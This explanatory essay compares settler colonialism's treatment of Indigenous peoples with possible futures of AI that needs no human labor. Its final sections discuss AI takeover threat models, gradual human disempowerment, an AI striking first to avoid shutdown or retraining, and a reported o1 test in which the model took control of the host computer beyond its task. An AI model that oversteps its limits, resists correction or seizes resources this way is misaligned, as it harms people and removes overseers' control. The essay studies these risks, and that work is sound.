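The lowest point of Australia's Indigenous population is uncertain. North Coast Voices (2022), a blog, gives a census figure of 72,000 for 1921, while Creative Spirits' *Aboriginal population in Australia* gives both 93,200 and about 117,000 for 1900. The 2021 census counted 812,728 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, 25 percent more than in 2016. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Understanding change in counts of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians* (2024) found that births, deaths and migration explained less than half of that increase. The rest came from better census coverage and from people who had not been identified as Indigenous, by themselves or their families,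 in 2016.

Counting only births, deaths and migration, the Indigenous population still grew 11 percent in five years, though the census totals overstate the growth. More people are willing to identify as Indigenous, which is also evidence that assimilation failed, at least in its aim of making these peoples disappear.

### When separate bands had to share a reservation

American officials tried to create as few reservations per tribe as they could, which freed more land and saved money. They often put bands that had always governed themselves under a single administration. Dippel (2014) examines whether this still affects incomes.

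Dippel used anthropological records to find out which tribes had consisted of independent bands, and treaties and local histories to find out which bands the government had put together. In his 2011 draft, 80 of the 182 reservations combined formerly independent bands. Average income per person on those reservations was $8,195 in the 2000 census, compared with $12,198 on the others. After allowing for other differences, such as location and resources, he found that combining bands lowered income by about 30 percent.

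Bands too weak or divided to win their own reservations might have become poorer anyway, so Dippel also compared reservations belonging to the same tribe, such as the Jicarilla Apache reservation and the Mescalero one, which combined three Apache bands. He then used nineteenth-century mining to isolate variation that the bands had not caused. Gold or silver on a band's homeland gave the government more reason to combine it with others, as in his model, but had nothing to do with how well the band governed itself. Both methods gave similar results. Mining rushes could also have done lasting harm by bringing hunger and disease, but measurements of about 12,000 Native people in the 1890s showed at most a small effect on height.

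The gap was small in 1990. Most of it opened over the next decade, after the federal government had given reservation governments more responsibility. Dippel concludes that old divisions between bands produced political conflict, which led to worse government and discouraged business. *The Role of Cultural and Formal Institutions in American Indian Economic Development* (Jorgensen and Taylor, 2014) reports that reservation economies as a whole grew about three times as fast as the U.S. economy in the 1990s, so the combined reservations seem to have missed much of this growth.

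Marra (2022), in *Historical Wrongs and Socioeconomic Participation*, points out that white people living on the combined reservations were not significantly poorer, although one might expect them to be if bad local government were the whole explanation. She suggests that Native residents withdrew from public and economic life because they distrusted the government. As evidence, she reports that turnout in presidential elections was 2 to 3 percentage points lower in counties containing such reservations. But many voters in those counties are not Native, and bad local government may affect white residents less because they depend much less on tribal courts and employers. Distrust also does not easily explain why the gap was so small before 1990.

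### What survivors could use later

Carlos and colleagues write that Native Americans went from having some of the world's highest living standards to having some of the lowest incomes and life expectancies in the United States. For generations they had little say over the rules they lived under. The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 returned some authority to tribes, but Dippel notes that it gave reservation councils control over courts as well as lawmaking, without the usual checks on their power.

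The Anishinaabe writer Gerald Vizenor uses the word "survivance" to describe survival as something people actively do. Communities that had kept their members, some land and a legal identity could eventually use the colonizers' institutions. Former students of Canada's residential schools, who call themselves Survivors, brought several thousand court cases that led to the largest class-action lawsuit in the country's history. At the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's first national event in 2010, the Survivor Alma Mann Scott said, "The healing is happening—the reconciliation."

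In the United States, Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet Nation, led a lawsuit over the government's mismanagement of income from allotted land. Each generation of heirs had divided the original plots into smaller shares, making the land hard to use and the income hard to track. The government settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, including $1.9 billion to deal with the divided plots. By 2022 it had bought shares equal to about 3 million acres from willing sellers and returned them to tribes, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs. About 2.4 million separate shares remained.

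## Why did settler states last when other colonies became independent?

Lawsuits and land purchases have returned a little of what Native nations in the United States lost, but settlers' descendants and other newcomers still govern the country. The same is true of Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In Africa, settlers lost power in four countries between 1962 and 1994.

The table gives rounded population shares from censuses and estimates of about 1960.

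| Country | European | Native | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 10% | 90% | Independent under Algerian rule, 1962 |
| Kenya | under 1% | 97% | Independent under African rule, 1963 |
| Southern Rhodesia | 5–6% | 94% | Majority rule, as Zimbabwe, 1980 |
| South Africa | 19% | 68% | Majority rule, 1994 |
| New Zealand | 92% | 7% | Settler-founded state remains |
| Canada | 97% | 1% | Settler-founded state remains |
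| Australia | 98% | 1% | Settler-founded state remains |
| United States | 89% | 0.3% | Settler-founded state remains |

Settler rule ended where natives were the majority and lasted where they were a small minority. The native shares of the population in 1960 were themselves a result of colonization. Disease, killing and immigration had made natives a small minority in four of these countries long before anyone proposed independence for them. Frankema and colleagues point out that the United States might never have become a typical settler colony if more of its indigenous people had survived European germs and weapons.

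### What a native majority could do

Algerian nationalists went to war against France in 1954. France sent more than 400,000 soldiers, and by 1960 they had broken up most of the guerrilla units inside the country. But France claimed Algeria as part of its own territory, so equal votes for nine million Algerians would have given them a large bloc in the French parliament. Denying them equal votes meant occupying the country indefinitely. President Charles de Gaulle decided to withdraw. Some generals and settlers rebelled, but most of the army obeyed Paris. Most of the million Europeans in Algeria left for France in 1962.

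Britain defeated the Mau Mau uprising in Kenya in the 1950s, killing more than 10,000 Africans. But in 1960 it agreed to an African majority in the colony's legislature. The settlers had no army of their own. Britain later lent Kenya money to buy out those who wanted to leave.

Native forces therefore lost most of the fighting in both countries and still won independence. Their numbers made it expensive to rule them by force, and any fair election would have removed the settlers from power. Countries with settler majorities could extend the vote with much less risk to settler control. Canada let all First Nations people vote in federal elections from 1960, and Australia did the same for Aboriginal people in 1962.

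White rule lasted longer in Southern Rhodesia than in Algeria, even though settlers were a larger share of Algeria's population. Rhodesia's settlers, however, had governed themselves since 1923 and controlled their own army. According to *Settler Colonialism* (2008), Africa's settler societies could develop independently because they heavily exploited African land and labor. In 1965 Rhodesia's white government declared independence from Britain to prevent majority rule. It held out, eventually calling up white men in their fifties, until guerrilla war, sanctions and pressure from South Africa forced it to accept the elections of 1980.

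Settlers' willingness to hold out also depended on whether they had somewhere else to go. Richard Solomon argues in *How Settler Colonies Fail* (Spectre, 2025) that Algeria's Europeans were French citizens who could move to France, while no European state was eager to take in white South Africans.

Majority rule did not automatically return the land. Algeria's government took over the farms that Europeans had abandoned, but Zimbabwe left most white-owned farms alone until 2000. A 2017 government audit in South Africa found that white people still owned 72 percent of the farmland held by individuals.

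### Could native workers stop the economy?

In January 1973, about 2,000 workers at a brick factory in Durban, South Africa, stopped work to demand higher pay. Nearly 100,000 people in and around the city went on strike over the next three months. Most were Africans, whose unions had no legal standing. They avoided naming leaders whom the police could arrest, and many employers gave them small raises instead of trying to replace them.

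In 1946, South African police crushed a strike by some 70,000 African gold miners within a week. By the 1970s, however, factories relied on experienced African workers who were much harder to replace. The government legalized African unions in 1979, hoping to control them. In 1985, many of these unions joined a new federation, COSATU, which had about half a million members and organized strikes against apartheid as well as for wages.

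Solomon draws on work by Mona Younis and Ran Greenstein, who compared South Africa with Palestine. Apartheid's economy depended on Black workers, so the African National Congress (ANC) and its allies could use strikes against it. The Zionist labor market mostly excluded Palestinians, whose national movement developed largely in refugee camps outside the country. The Palestinian movement could not do the same damage by striking, and relied more on armed struggle.

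The leverage workers gained from striking had limits. When Algerian nationalists called an eight-day general strike in Algiers in 1957, paratroopers forced people back to work and broke open the closed shops. South African mining companies dismissed about 50,000 strikers in 1987. The ANC's armed wing never seriously threatened the South African army, but the government also faced growing economic pressure from abroad. Foreign banks stopped renewing the country's loans in 1985, and the United States Congress imposed sanctions the next year. President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC in February 1990, three months after the Berlin Wall opened. With Soviet power fading, white voters had less reason to fear that the ANC would bring in communism.

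The end of the Cold War best explains why de Klerk acted in 1990, but it explains less well why he needed a settlement at all. Strikes and revolts in the Black townships had made the old system hard to restore and had helped scare off the banks. A government that could have run its mines and factories without Black workers would have been under much less pressure to settle.

Where settlers kept native people nearby for their labor, those people could hurt them by refusing to work. By contrast, Aboriginal stockmen who went on strike in northern Australia in 1966 could stop work on a cattle station, but not the national economy.

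### Which peoples the United Nations counted as colonized

In December 1960, the United Nations General Assembly declared that all peoples had a right to self-determination and called for an end to colonial rule. The next day, it adopted a test for deciding which territories were colonies. A territory was presumed to be a colony if it was geographically separate from the country that ran it and ethnically or culturally distinct. Lawyers call this the "salt-water" test because an ocean usually separated the two.

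Belgium had argued in the 1950s that governments owed native peoples inside independent states, including those of the Americas, the same duties that colonial powers owed their colonial subjects. Belgium still ruled the Congo and wanted to turn the criticism back on its critics, but its self-interest did not make the argument wrong. Latin American governments, which had Indigenous populations of their own, opposed the argument. Asian and African governments had reason to fear that their minorities would secede.

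The United Nations' 1962 list, *Non-Self-Governing Territories*, shows the effect. It includes Kenya and Southern Rhodesia but no Native nation on the U.S. mainland. The only entries under the United States are American Samoa, Guam and the U.S. Virgin Islands. Hawaii had left the list in 1959, when it became a state. More than 2,000 miles of ocean separated it from the mainland, but Native Hawaiians were by then a minority of its voters.

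The test did little to bring about independence in the African cases. Britain had accepted majority rule in Kenya months earlier, France denied that Algeria was a colony, and South Africa was already an independent state. Rhodesia is a better example of the law's influence, because no government formally recognized its declaration of independence and the Security Council imposed sanctions. The rules probably had the most effect on the peoples they left out, who could not ask the United Nations for a vote on independence.

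In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration that explicitly extended self-determination to indigenous peoples. But as *Self-determination and territorial integrity* (2022) explains, that right conflicts with the principle that states keep their territory. The declaration rules out breaking up existing states. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States cast the only votes against it, and all four later endorsed it.

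### Why Indonesia settled New Guinea and Australia did not

McNamee asks instead why states stop sending settlers. He compares the two halves of New Guinea. Australia annexed the east in stages from 1902 and planned to fill it with white farmers. Indonesia took over the west, West Papua, from the Dutch in 1963, after its president had campaigned against colonialism around the world.

Indonesia moved 300,000 farmers to West Papua in the 1980s and 1990s, and indigenous Papuans became a minority in much of the territory. The program grew after separatists based across the border attacked in 1984, and the government placed settlers in lowland border areas and near valuable minerals. Australia gave Papua New Guinea independence in 1975. It had attracted only about 1,500 white settlers there over the century, because farmers could do better near Australian cities.

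By McNamee's figures, each country spent about $1.5 billion, or $5,000 per settler for Indonesia and $1 million per settler for Australia. Solomon instead gives $5,000 as the cost per family, and $1 million as a 1953 estimate of what Australia would have had to spend per settler. The two countries may therefore not have spent the same amount, but Australian settlers were far more expensive in both accounts.

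McNamee argues that rising incomes at home end settlement. Across countries, he finds that large settlement programs become rare once income per person passes about $6,000. Israel is wealthy and still has settlers in the West Bank, but he points out that most of them live within commuting distance of Israeli cities. Gaza was too far for most commuters, and Israel never attracted more than 10,000 settlers there before removing them in 2005.

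He also applies the argument to northern Australia, where cattle stations depended on Aboriginal workers. He argues that the government turned to Aboriginal labor only after failing to attract whites, and that if enough white farmers had come, they would have displaced the Aboriginal people there too. That is plausible, and it means that settlers' need for native labor could depend on how many settlers came.

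Solomon finds the book least satisfying on native resistance. It treats natives mainly as a burden on the state and covers little about when they fight, flee or quietly sabotage their rulers. McNamee writes that Papua New Guinea's leaders controlled little about their independence except its timing. That may be fair for Papua New Guinea, but it would poorly describe Algeria, where the settlers were well established and left because of a war.

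Rising wages can explain why new settlers stop coming, but not why existing settlers lose power. The United States and Australia became rich, and their settlers stayed. The end of settlement also does not necessarily bring freedom to the indigenous population. When China could no longer attract enough Han settlers to Xinjiang, it turned to mass imprisonment and the suppression of Uyghur births.

### What native minorities have regained

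Where settlers remained the majority, native peoples have won land, money and some authority without regaining control of the country. In the 1990s New Zealand apologized to Waikato-Tainui for invading and confiscating their land, and to Ngāi Tahu for unfair land purchases in the South Island. Each group received a settlement worth NZ$170 million, a small fraction of the land's value by then. In 1999 Canada created the territory of Nunavut, where Inuit are a large majority and so control the elected government.

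No Australian government had signed a treaty with Aboriginal people until Victoria did in November 2025. According to Harry Hobbs in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *The new Victorian government has vowed to repeal the First Nations Treaty*, the treaty created Gellung Warl, a body that includes an elected assembly, a monitor of government performance and an organization that continues the state's inquiry into past injustice. The treaty also committed both sides to negotiate further agreements.

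Aboriginal voters elected Gellung Warl's members in April 2026. In November the Liberal and National parties, which had promised to repeal the treaty legislation, won the state election by a landslide. *New Vic Premier removes Indigenous flags from briefing room* (Brennan, 2026) reports that the new premier, Jess Wilson, confirmed the plan to repeal on December 1. She says repeal will save A$1 billion over ten years, but that figure excludes the cost of the new Aboriginal affairs department she wants to create. *What Now for Victoria’s Treaty?* (Pakana) reports that the government has promised to act within its first 100 days. As of early December, the law was still in force.

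Gellung Warl (2026) called the treaty "an act of unity and peace" and offered to work with the new government. But Aboriginal people are about 1 percent of Victoria's population, too few to protect the treaty by voting. Some related institutions may be harder to remove. The independent body that oversees negotiations and a fund that supports Aboriginal negotiators rest on separate laws, so repealing the 2025 act would not by itself abolish them.

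### New Caledonia's unsettled status

New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, falls between the African colonies and the settler-majority countries. Its indigenous people, the Kanak, were 41 percent of the population in 2019, and Europeans were 24 percent. Most of the others had mixed ancestry or came from elsewhere in the Pacific and Asia. Neither group has a majority, so whether the territory becomes independent depends heavily on who may vote.

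In 1972 French Prime Minister Pierre Messmer wrote that immigration could keep Kanak nationalists in the minority in New Caledonia. This fits McNamee's view that states use settlers to hold territory. France was already rich, but a nickel mining boom still attracted newcomers, which shows that a rich country can find settlers if the frontier offers good wages.

The Kanak leader Jean-Marie Tjibaou and the loyalist Jacques Lafleur approved the Matignon accords in June 1988, ending years of violence in New Caledonia (Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes, *Les accords de Matignon*, 2026). The Nouméa Accord of 1998 gave the territory more self-government, restricted the vote in local elections mainly to long-term residents and promised referendums on independence. Support for independence rose from 43 percent in the 2018 referendum to 47 percent in 2020. Most Kanak boycotted the third referendum, in 2021,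 after France refused to postpone it during the pandemic, and independence lost overwhelmingly.

In 2024 France tried to let more recent residents vote in New Caledonia's local elections. Kanak protests turned into months of unrest in which fourteen people died. Enbata's *Nouveaux rapports de force en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), from a Basque nationalist weekly, blames President Emmanuel Macron for undoing part of what the two accords had achieved.

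An agreement signed at Bougival, near Paris, in July 2025 offered a "State of New Caledonia" with its own nationality and wider powers. The main independence coalition, the FLNKS, rejected it and then rejected a revised version in January 2026, according to PINA's *Pro-independence FLNKS ‘unequivocally’ reject latest agreement for New Caledonia* (2026).

Local elections followed in June. *Loyalist surge in New Caledonia, but Congress remains balanced* (Maclellan, 2026) reports that the main loyalist alliance won 24 of the 54 seats in Congress from the Southern Province alone. Éveil océanien, a party supported mainly by other Pacific Islanders, won four there. In July, the two agreed to govern together and set aside their differences over independence, according to *Comment l’Éveil océanien et Les Loyalistes-Le Rassemblement ont trouvé un accord* (Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes, 2026).

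New Caledonia therefore remains French, with no agreement on its future. Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *L’UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027* (2026) reports that in late August the UPM, a smaller pro-independence party, declared the Bougival agreement over. The party still wants the state and the nationality that the agreement offered, and is watching what the candidates in France's 2027 presidential election propose.

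## Would AI that needs no human labor treat humans as settlers treated natives?

African workers could put pressure on apartheid because South Africa's mines and factories could not run without them. Some people who write about AI worry that all of humanity could lose this kind of leverage. They have in mind labor-independent AI, meaning AI that, with the machines it controls, can maintain and extend itself without human work. The argument from colonial history has four premises:

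1. Colonizers mostly kept native people whose labor they needed.
2. Colonizers displaced native people whose labor they did not need and who held something they wanted.
3. Labor-independent AI would not need human labor.
4. Humans hold land, energy and materials that such AI could use.

The argument that AI would displace humans if it did not need their labor assumes that the AI would be strong enough to do so and that nothing, including its own goals, would hold it back. Needing people's labor did not always protect them, since the Herero died even though the colony needed theirs. Fiji is a more hopeful exception to the colonial pattern. Fijians kept most of their land after Indians had replaced them on the plantations, because the governor still depended on their chiefs and taxes.

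In January 2026 the economist James D. Miller published a catalog of thirteen ways that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could go wrong, and matched each with historical precedents. One was Australia, where a society with better technology and organization took the land of small, scattered communities and treated their values as negligible. Miller thinks a superintelligence could gradually take over resources and institutions in the same way, until human interests no longer counted. But he lists Australia alongside Mexico and Peru, where the Spanish lived off native labor for centuries. His examples show how a stronger group gets its way, without settling whether it then exploits the weaker group or removes it.

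In *AI is Anti-Indigenous*, an article for the Sogorea Te' Land Trust, King (2026) calls AI a new colonial force because of its present effects on the planet and on Indigenous communities. King denies that AI is intelligent and considers the term a marketing tactic. The criticism concerns what companies are doing now, so it does not depend on the four premises.

### Why gains from trade might not be enough to live on

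A common economic reply to fears about AI is the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a human needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the human uses 10,000 joules to get what would otherwise have taken 20,000. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20.

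The principle compares trading with leaving each other alone and omits the option of taking what the other party has. In the example, the AI saves 10 joules by trading. If it took the human's 10,000 joules instead, it could make 500 videos.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, makes this objection with a colonial example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He accepts that trade can benefit both sides, but argues that Europeans did not always stand to gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, because "their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." The keep-or-remove formula makes the same comparison between the surplus from people and the rent from land.

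Yudkowsky also points out that engines doomed horses by making their work worth less than their hay, even though horses could still do useful work. In the formula, a worker's output, y, can likewise fall below s, the cost of keeping the worker alive, while staying above zero. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximize output, but not what anyone gets paid.

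*What about the horses* argues that humans are unlikely to be displaced as horses were, and that humans and AI are not perfect substitutes. If that is right, people will probably always be worth employing at something, but they may not earn enough to live on. That depends largely on whether AI labor stays scarce. Companies can run more copies of an AI as long as they can get more chips and electricity. The economist Noah Smith thinks comparative advantage could preserve human jobs, but concedes there would be a problem if people had to outbid AI for electricity and farmland.

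In an online debate, a reader disputed one writer's remark that Europeans had not traded much with Native Americans. The reader said the two groups had traded intensively, citing furs, deerskins, land purchases and wampum (shell beads), which was once legal currency in Massachusetts. The writer answered that Europeans had still stolen far more than they traded.

The deerskin trade was large, but it did not save the Creeks and Cherokees from removal once cotton planters wanted their land. Its size therefore does not make the comparison with AI more reassuring.

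### Losing influence without being conquered

In 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine described the "intelligence curse," a danger that requires neither a hostile AI nor a war. Governments build schools and roads partly because productive people pay more tax, and companies treat workers well when those workers are hard to replace. If AI did the work, governments and companies would lose these incentives. The people who owned the AI would resemble the settlers, and the AI would be more like their sheep, which made land profitable without its inhabitants' labor.

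Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, who propose a tax on the use of AI, give a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood that shows what governments could lose. The most a government can raise by taxing labor, as a share of national income, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, so 1 − α is labor's share, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks in response to the tax. If ε is 1 and labor's share is 60 percent, roughly the American figure, the government can raise at most 37.5 percent of national income from the tax. If labor's share falls to 10 percent, the maximum falls to about 9 percent.

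Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live on oil or mineral income instead of their citizens' taxes. A government that does not need its people's work may neglect them, but it does not have to. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues say that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but Drago and Laine's figures contradict this for Oman.

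Drago and Laine accept this and try to explain the exceptions. Norway already had a strong democracy when it found oil, and some Gulf rulers paid for welfare because they feared revolt. Fear of revolt might not restrain a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the economy, culture and the state. It argues that institutions serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse an order. Competition would push companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI, so humans could lose influence even if each AI did what its owner asked.

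Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people live comfortably but no longer steer their societies. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America today, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but remain marginal within modern states. In the worse outcome, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities. Governments could redistribute the income from AI, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

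The closest colonial parallel is probably the cattle stations of northern Australia, whose owners evicted Aboriginal workers they no longer needed without having to conquer them again. Those workers could at least vote and claim unemployment benefits, and most humans would also start with some political rights and property. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less as politicians rely on AI to write and explain laws. This is the most speculative part of their argument, since voters would have many chances to notice that they were losing influence.

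### How much human work AI still needs

In January 2026 Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, proposed calling an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need robots to mine quartz, turn it into chips, and build and repair power plants. An AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would destroy itself too, but Cotra thinks AI could take over the world while it still depended on people for physical work.

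In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how long AI will need human labor. Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee does not dispute this.

AI has replaced human work fastest in software and research. Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI has begun to solve long-standing problems in mathematics.

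Physical work has changed much less. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* estimates that AI could make engineering in chip factories 100 to 1,000 times faster, but that the factories would still need people to repair equipment. These technicians are already scarce, although AI could help train more. Advanced chips also require extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the circuit patterns. Their manufacturer, ASML, makes only about 65 a year.

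Much of what technicians know is not written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee also mentions jobs scattered across mines, crawl spaces and telephone poles, where a robot might do 99 percent of the work but still need a person nearby. Cotra also thinks that if humans died while they were still maintaining the power plants, AI might struggle to build enough robots to keep the grid running.

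Industrial robots have become common, as Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) shows. Humanoid robots, which could in principle do a wider range of jobs, are still rare. Companies shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 (Yu, 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*). In October, Sellers reported in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (2026) that shipments had quadrupled in 2026, but that most of the machines were in laboratories and showrooms.

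Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee thinks the chance within twenty years is less than 10 percent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Cotra believes that robots mainly lack good enough minds, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are a serious obstacle too, because robots have clumsy hands and break down too often. Progress in software since their forecasts makes Cotra's view of robot minds more plausible, but there is still little evidence that robots can work cheaply for years without human repairs.

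AI may stop needing human mental labor before it stops needing human physical labor. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects AI to direct large numbers of people doing physical work before fully autonomous robot factories exist. Lee imagines workers with cameras and earpieces being told exactly what to do. If the AI were in charge, this would resemble the mines of Potosí, where the Spanish forced native people to work, more than the sheep runs of Australia, where settlers drove Aboriginal people off their land.

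But AI that needed some people would not necessarily need everyone. Lee thinks such a society would need tens of millions of workers, while Cotra suggests thousands might eventually be enough. Either number is a tiny fraction of humanity. In California, the demand for Native servants did not protect the communities they came from.

### Would AI want what humans occupy?

Settlers wanted land to farm and to leave to their children. It is less obvious why a computer program would want anyone's land. Some critics of the colonial comparison say AI has no goals of its own and does nothing until a person prompts it.

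Yudkowsky answers that training AI to solve harder problems makes it more persistent. His example is a security test in which o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to break into a piece of software. The software failed to start because of a fault in the test, so the model searched the network, found a way to control the computer running the test, and started the software with a command that revealed the answer. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep making AI more persistent because persistent systems earn more money. He argues that a superintelligence with many goals would probably have at least one that more energy could serve, so it would keep collecting energy until it had surrounded the sun.

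The o1 episode is good evidence that AI can be resourceful in pursuing a task, but not that it would seek unlimited energy. The critics' point about prompts is not very reassuring, because a person can give an AI an open-ended goal. AI could also take up land without wanting anything, if its owners kept paying for more sites and electricity. In the 1830s, London investors similarly helped finance the trade in Native land in the American South without needing to live there.

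Machines do not need rain or good soil, so AI might be able to use deserts, or eventually space, instead of the places where most people live. The Cree around Hudson Bay kept their homes partly because few settlers wanted subarctic forest. But reserves were safe only until someone wanted the land, and AI's demand for land could grow much faster than settlers' demand did. The white population of the United States doubled about every 25 years between 1780 and 1870. Binder estimates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If its use of land grew at the same rate, an economy that started on a thousandth of the Earth's land would need all of it in about ten years. It would probably use land more efficiently as it grew, which would slow this down, but empty space could still run out quickly.

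Yudkowsky extends this reasoning to the whole solar system. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, but he argues that an AI indifferent to humans would have no reason to give up even that.

### Is AI trained on human writing like a settler?

The most important difference between the two cases is probably that humans build AI, choose what it learns from, and can test and retrain it while it still depends on them, whereas native peoples had no say in how settlers grew up or what they believed. Also, much of the native population of the Americas died in epidemics that no one had planned, so the death toll there is a poor forecast of what AI would do.

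*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing, or even partly successful attempts to instill human values, might make AI care enough to keep humanity alive if doing so took almost no resources. Similarly, the essay argues, humans would probably save a civilization of intelligent octopuses from extinction if they easily could. People might then survive without ever regaining control of their future, much as many native peoples survived on reserves.

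Colonial settlers had human values too, however, and those values did not prevent the violence. Las Casas and Trotha both came from Christian Europe, and human writing includes the arguments of both men. Developers can try to make an AI behave more like Las Casas, but good behavior while it is weak would be weak evidence of how it would behave once it was powerful. Yudkowsky points out that we cannot infer that someone does not want power if they have never had the chance to take it.

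The AI systems' values would also have to last. The hopeful case in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* depends on AI systems preventing unintended changes in their own values and their successors'. Hawaii is an example of values changing across generations, as the missionaries' descendants had turned to plantation agriculture within a generation or two.

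## What besides labor could give AI a reason to keep humans?

An AI that had no use for human labor might have other reasons to keep humans alive. It might tax what they produce, trade with them, make an agreement with them to avoid a war, or care about them slightly. Colonizers had all of these reasons at one time or another, so their record is a rough test of each.

### Taxing people instead of taking everything

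Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a superintelligence that is too strong for any government to punish and gives no weight to human welfare. In his example it wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. If the AI takes everything at once, humans have little reason to produce more. If it takes only part, as a tax, they keep producing. Its choice depends on four quantities:

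- S is what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything.
- s is what it gets in each later year after doing that.
- T is what it gets every year if it taxes instead.
- δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value it puts now on a unit of zinc that it will receive next year. A patient AI has a δ close to 1.

Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ) to the AI, while taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

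δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10. The AI then prefers to tax if δ is at least 0.78. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and taking everything is worth 190. If δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and taking everything 110. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He applies the same reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient AI would feed, heal and educate its slaves if that increased their output over time.

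Spanish Peru fits this model fairly well. Encomenderos with temporary grants had reason to take what they could quickly, while the Crown expected to rule indefinitely and wanted communities that could keep paying tribute.

But the model assumes that s is smaller than T, so the AI loses income once it has ruined the humans. Thompson defends this assumption by appealing to comparative advantage, which he thinks would make it cheaper for the AI to leave some production to humans. If machines could use the land and mines in place of humans, s might be 40. The condition would then require δ to be more than 1, which is impossible, so even the most patient AI would take everything. Patience would make removal more attractive, because the AI would value the land's future income more. Australian and American settlers were patient in this way, and wanting farms to leave to their children gave them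 a reason to clear the land of its inhabitants.

Thompson also considers several superintelligences that each control a different area. If one took too much, people could move their production to a rival, so each would have to limit what it took. Competition between English and French buyers helped Native fur traders in this way, but rivals compete for people only while those people have something to sell.

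In his bleakest model, the AI has only one chance to take what humans have. Humans respond by producing just enough to live on, so there is little to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance, and it does so if β ≥ I/E, where E is the value of the trade to the AI, I is what it gets by ignoring humans, and β is the discount factor it applies to a payoff it has to wait for. If E is 10 and I is 6, the AI pays when β is at least 0.6. If β is lower, it ignores humans, and they stay poor.

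African farmers who could live off their own fields were in a similar position until colonial governments took their land and taxed them. The model does not allow this response. Credit could also be dangerous, as when Jefferson proposed using Native people's debts to get their land.

Thompson says little about an AI that needs nothing from humans. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them but might do them great harm as a side effect of pursuing its own goals. Humans might then bribe it to stop, if the deal was easy enough to define and enforce. He argues that the greater the harm, the more reason humans would have to find a way to bribe it.

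People with good reason to bargain may have nothing to offer. Aboriginal people in southeastern Australia had every reason to want the sheep gone, but they owned nothing that a sheep farmer valued more than the pasture. An AI that didn't need human labor could likewise still want the land, energy or metals that humans use. If it wanted none of these, it is hard to see what humans could offer it.

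### Giving AI property and contracts

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a way to make peace profitable for both sides. Under present law an AI system is its owner's property. If it pursues goals the owner does not want, the owner can shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts will take the owner's side. An AI capable of planning would expect this and might attack first. Humans who foresaw an attack would have more reason to act quickly themselves. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the situation with these payoffs:

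| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000, although they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A contract not to attack would not solve the problem, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it, but courts can enforce small contracts. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 deals each has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so the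 law could punish it with fines.

The evidence for this argument includes research on trade and violence. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today.
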